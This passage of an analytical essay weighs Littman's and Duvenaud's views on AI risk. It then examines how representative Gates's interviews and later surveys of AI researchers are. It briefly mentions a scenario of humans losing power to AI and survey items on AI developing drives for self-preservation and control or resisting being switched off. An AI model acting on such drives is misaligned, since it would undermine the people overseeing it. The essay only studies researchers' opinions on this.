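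Littman distrusted extrapolation in AI for a related reason. He talked to the blogger Jeff Kaufman in July 2017, and Kaufman wrote it up as *Conversation with Michael Littman*. In a follow-up email, Littman wrote that physicists can work out what happens when more energy or gravity is concentrated in one place, but that intelligence isn't a physical quantity and nobody knows that more computation will produce more of it. He thought people would probably build AGI eventually, but only after many breakthroughs. Deep learning had turned out more brittle than he expected, and the results he tried to replicate often depended on getting several settings just right.

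Littman concluded that nobody could do productive work on superintelligence yet. He thought people who studied the risk were making consistent deductions without testing them against the world, and that if they couldn't tell whether they were making progress, they probably weren't. He was working on how to specify what people want from a machine, but he did so because it was useful now. Kaufman asked what Littman would work on if more engineering of existing methods were enough to reach AGI. Littman struggled to answer because the premise was so far from his beliefs, but he guessed that loss of control still wouldn't be among the most urgent problems.

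He still believes much of this in his interview with Scallan (2026), *From teaching machines to teaching people*. He says neural networks have made reinforcement learning, his own field, "more solved in a practical sense" but no better understood. These systems still need to see almost every possibility before they decide well, and they don't make creative leaps as animals do. He doesn't think more examples will fix this, because a system has to act, see the consequences and adjust. That process is slow for a household robot, which also faces too many special cases. It works in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof and the system can learn from the result.

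The exception for mathematics limits Littman's older argument that the need for experiment holds progress to human speed. A proof checker lets a machine experiment without touching the physical world, so the argument no longer applies wherever a computer can do the checking. Littman's doubts apply better to robots. Mathematics is also the kind of intellectual work that Duvenaud expected expensive AI to reach between 2027 and 2032, and AI reached it sooner.

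In 2015 Littman dismissed predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" (Polhemus, 2015, *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*). Ten years later, on the podcast in Amii's *Why AI isn't as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025), he said that people are in charge and "Programs are not in charge, they're programs." While he was a division director at the National Science Foundation, overseeing $200 million a year in research funding (Brown University, 2025), he also told an Info-Tech podcast that people should be "appropriately wary" of AI but not too afraid to try it.

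Duvenaud's scenario could happen without a computer waking up and with people still formally in charge. He compares them to kings, who once had absolute power and became figureheads. The two men disagree less about the near future. Littman told Ocean State Media that chatbots let people give a computer tasks without learning a programming language, which he finds empowering. Duvenaud expects AI to make life better for most people at first.

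Both are established professors of machine learning, and their disagreement shows how far apart experts in the field could be, but we can't tell from two people who agreed to be named how many of their colleagues were on either side. At the end of his interview, Duvenaud told Gates he had realized he didn't know how mainstream his views were, even within AI safety, and that he would love to read the paper and find out what the others had said.

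## How far do the transcripts show what mainstream machine learning researchers thought?

One EA Forum reader of *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* thought the transcripts showed that AI safety was out of touch. When this reader asked people in AI safety what AI researchers made of the arguments about AGI, they usually weren't sure, and guessed that researchers hadn't thought about them much. But many of the researchers interviewed seemed to know the arguments well and to have more nuanced views than those guesses suggested. The reader worried that AI safety was insular and missing the thoughts of people who in many cases had "spent their working life thinking about AGI".

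Gates replied that most of the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the large sample had not thought much about the world 50 years ahead or heard of AI alignment. The five individually selected researchers had thought about alignment "uncommonly much", which didn't surprise Gates, who had chosen them for their opinions on safety.

### Five of 11, or five of 97

Those five people are 45% of the released transcripts (5 of 11) but only 5% of the interviews (5 of 97). Maheen Shermohammed and Gates's tally of answers from all 97 interviews, released in February 2023, found that about 40 people (41%) had heard of AI alignment. If all five were among them, then about 35 of the 92 conference authors (38%) had heard of it, and a typical group of six conference authors would include two or three who had. Adding the five makes seven or eight out of eleven. Someone who read all eleven transcripts could therefore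 easily overestimate how many AI researchers had heard of alignment, putting the share at about two-thirds.

Gates warned that even the six conference transcripts weren't fully representative. The other five transcripts became a smaller problem when Gates released 72 more, since those five make up only 6% of the 83 now public.

Other readers wanted the transcripts for purposes that don't need a representative sample. One planned to use them to choose wording for projects meant to appeal to AI researchers outside the alignment community. Another thought the CEO example should be used more often to introduce alignment to people who already know about AI. Two EA Forum posts from July 2022, *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* and *Reasons I've been hesitant about high levels of near-ish AI risk*, linked to the transcripts. An objection can be worth answering even if only one researcher holds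 it. But the reader who called AI safety insular was making a claim about how many researchers knew the arguments, and eleven transcripts are poor evidence for that.

### Who answered the email

The conference authors also selected themselves by choosing to reply. Gates estimated from memory that usually fewer than 5% of the people contacted replied. At that rate, Gates must have written to more than 1,840 people to get 92 interviews. Gates described those who replied as friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to talk about their work, help out or earn some money.

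When few researchers reply, their answers alone put only loose limits on the share of all researchers who have heard of alignment. If a fraction r reply, and a share p of those who reply and a share q of the rest have heard of it, the overall share is rp + (1 − r)q. With r = 0.05 and p = 0.41, this is about 0.02 + 0.95q. The 0.02 comes from the interviews, but nobody measured q, so without some assumption about the people who didn't reply, the overall share could be anywhere from 2% to 97%.

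It is reasonable to assume that q is fairly close to p, because the email didn't mention AI safety, so few people could have accepted or refused because of their views on it. Those who accepted are more likely to have differed from those who refused in personality, free time and need for money. Those differences probably had little effect on whether someone had heard of alignment, but they may have had more effect on whether someone agreed with Gates, since a person friendly enough to give a stranger an hour may also be more willing to go along with their arguments.

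Most of the 97 were also early in their careers. Their median age, estimated from when they finished their first degree, was about 30, and the largest group was PhD students, of whom there were 38. More senior researchers were somewhat more likely to have heard of AI safety and alignment. The five were generally more senior, which is another reason they gave a misleading picture of the rest.

### How Gates affected the answers

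Gates presented the case for worrying about AI without anyone presenting the case against it. In *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22*, cvgig asked why anyone would build an AI chief executive to maximize profit rather than happiness. Gates later returned to this with "wow, ahead of the game there", explained that optimizing for all human values was in some sense the goal of alignment research, and mentioned that the field had money. Gates then asked what would cause cvgig to work on long-term risks, a question that is harder to answer with "nothing" after such a compliment.

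Because cvgig didn't know until the end that Gates belonged to the alignment community, cvgig had less reason to please or annoy that community and probably answered more honestly. But Gates spent much of the conversation on one danger, so Gates's concern about it was easy to guess. Any pressure this put on cvgig had little effect, since cvgig declined to work on the problem and reported no particular change of mind.

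Gates also decided during each conversation what to ask. Gates was less likely to ask people about working on alignment if they thought AGI would never happen or rejected the two arguments, because Gates didn't want to frustrate them. Gates also tended not to ask people whether they had changed their minds if they seemed very unlikely to have done so, especially if they seemed frustrated. Leaving out the people most likely to say no raises the percentage who say yes. Gates asked both questions more often in the later interviews.

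### What the 97 people said

Shermohammed did most of the analysis. One helper read the transcripts and tagged the answers. Gates assisted and corrected some of the tags but didn't check them all. The tagging wasn't blind, and the analysts called it "somewhat haphazard". Gates didn't ask every researcher every question, so the main counts are out of different totals.

| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
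| Expected AGI eventually | 73 of 97 | 75% |
| Had heard of AI safety | about 74 of 97 | 76% |
| Had heard of AI alignment | about 40 of 97 | 41% |
| Potentially interested in alignment research | 13 of 55 | 24% |
| Said they had changed their mind about something | 24 of 58 | 41% |
| Reported a lasting effect on their beliefs 5 to 6 months later | 42 of 82 | 51% |
| Reported a new action at work 5 to 6 months later | 12 of 82 | 15% |

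Among the 73 interviewees who expected AGI, 32% put it within 50 years, 40% put it 50 to 200 years away, 18% more than 200 years away, and 28% gave a very wide range. These add up to more than 100% because some people gave more than one answer. The 32% who put it within 50 years were 23 people, less than a quarter of everyone interviewed.

Another 22% thought humanity would never build AGI, most often because they didn't see how current progress would lead to it. Some people changed their answer during the interview. Of the 30 who said at some point that AGI would never happen, nine also gave a date for it. Gates checked four of those nine, and all four had said "never" before giving a date.

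Opinion was split on both of Gates's arguments. Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. The analysts counted anyone who ever said "valid" as accepting the argument in their breakdowns, which gives 58% in favor. Counting anyone who ever said "invalid" as rejecting it would give 61% against. Because the majority depends on the counting rule, the data don't support a description much more precise than "split."

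Nearly everyone who accepted the arguments also expected AGI, but many others expected AGI and rejected the arguments. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were also more likely to accept both (a rank correlation of about 0.37). The analysts tested many such correlations without correcting for the number of tests, so a few would look meaningful by chance.

Of the people Gates asked, 24% were potentially interested in alignment research. That figure is probably too high for the whole group, because the 42 people Gates didn't ask were less likely to be interested. If none of them would have been, the share would be 13%. Three others already worked on alignment.

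The follow-up is less vulnerable to this problem. Gates emailed 86 participants and 82 replied, so even if the other four had all said no, 49% of the 86 would still have reported a lasting effect. The replies came before ChatGPT was released, so it can't have caused the effects they reported. But Gates asked only whether there had been a lasting effect, and someone who had become more skeptical could have said yes. There was no comparison group of researchers who had talked to Gates about something else for an hour.

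None of the 12 people who took a new action at work had said in the interview that they were interested in alignment research, which would be odd if the question measured real interest. Gates suspected that many took it to mean whether they were free to take on an alignment project close to their existing work. Asking people whether they had changed their mind was a better guide. Those who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people), though both answers are self-reported.

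### Was the reader right?

Among conference authors, the people in AI safety who guessed that researchers hadn't thought much about it were closer to the truth than the reader who corrected them. Forty people out of 97 may count as "many", but having heard of a term is very different from knowing the arguments behind it. Three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but cvgig, for one, thought it was closely related to AI ethics.

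The reader's argument about insularity was stronger. Thirty of the researchers who had never heard of AI alignment, roughly half of them, accepted its main argument when the interviewer explained it. About 60% of those who had heard of alignment accepted it, so hearing of the field beforehand made only a modest difference. The interviewer was a friendly advocate, and the figure might have been lower with a neutral one, but it still suggests that the alignment community could have found more agreement among mainstream researchers if it had talked to them sooner.

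### What larger surveys add

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. In the fall of 2023, 2,778 people responded who had published in the previous year at one or more of six leading venues, including NeurIPS and ICML. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better, but broadly agreed that research on reducing the risks should get higher priority.

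AI Impacts, which ran the survey, explained its methods in its *FAQ*. It wrote to about 20,000 researchers and 15% responded, at least three times Gates's rate. Like Gates, it paid people, but its invitation was vaguer and didn't mention risks. Its questions had fixed wording, and it didn't argue with anyone. It randomly assigned people to different versions of the extinction question to see whether small changes in wording affected the answers. The median answer was 10% for one version and 5% for the others. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so very few can have quit in annoyance at the subject.

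AI Impacts also checked whether worried people had pushed the result up by responding more often. Among respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was also 5%. This is good evidence that committed worriers didn't produce the headline figure. But people with no real opinion may also choose 5% because it sounds suitably small. It is hard to tell such answers from considered estimates in a questionnaire, but an interviewer could ask people how they arrived at the number.

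Researchers' answers also varied widely, which the median doesn't show. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered one version of the extinction question. Their median answer was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher numbers. Before a public event at Harvard, the organizers asked the audience a slightly different version, and the mean was 50.5%. They thought this was partly because the audience was self-selected, though the wording and date also differed.

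### Turning the interviews into a survey

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field had a language model extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews, then turned the top nine into agree-or-disagree statements for a questionnaire. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 took part. About 9% were AI safety researchers, many of whom had been on the same fellowship that supported Field's work.

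Field's survey gives rough frequencies for objections that the transcripts only illustrate. Of its respondents, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about, 35% that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, and 43% that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 77 and 43 add up to 120, at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both of the last two statements. These respondents thought the danger was exaggerated but still worth some researchers' attention, a mixed view like the one the forum reader had noticed in the transcripts.

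Field also found that 63% of respondents knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the idea behind Gates's instrumental argument, but 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control. People can hold a belief without knowing its technical name, so Gates's 41% for alignment may also understate how many researchers had met the worry in another form.

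Field suggested that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from real disagreement. The evidence for this is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation, and people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field also gave each person one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then presented the statements again. Three were warnings about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. The answers barely changed after any of the four texts.

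Field's result looks very different from the 51% who told Gates that an interview had affected their beliefs, but the two studies measured change differently. Field compared people's ratings before and after reading, while Gates asked people to judge for themselves whether they had changed. A long conversation may well persuade more than a few minutes of reading, because the interviewer can answer a person's particular objection, but testing this would require the same measure for both.

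### Newer interviews and a newer survey

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them (80%) named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample has some of the same problems as Gates's sample of eleven. Only 14% of the 182 people invited took part, and 10 of the 25 were found through personal connections or other participants' recommendations. Seven others had written papers about AI that improves itself or helps with research. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at the leading AI companies, and the academics were more skeptical that progress would become explosive. The share naming this risk could easily be much lower among ordinary conference authors.

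The interviews are more useful as a record of the reasons people gave. In 12 of them, participants told Field and colleagues that companies would keep their best research systems to themselves to avoid helping competitors. In 10, participants said companies would have to release them because they need revenue. Some participants expected a company to do both, by selling a weaker model and keeping the full one for its own staff. A questionnaire with only a yes-or-no question about whether companies would release such systems would have missed that answer.

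Opinion has probably shifted since Gates's interviews. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could favor a slowdown because of jobs or misuse without accepting the alignment argument. AI Impacts has kept its survey questions almost identical since 2016 so that it can measure changes in opinion directly. Gates's interviews can't be repeated in the same way, because fewer researchers today would be hearing the arguments for the first time.
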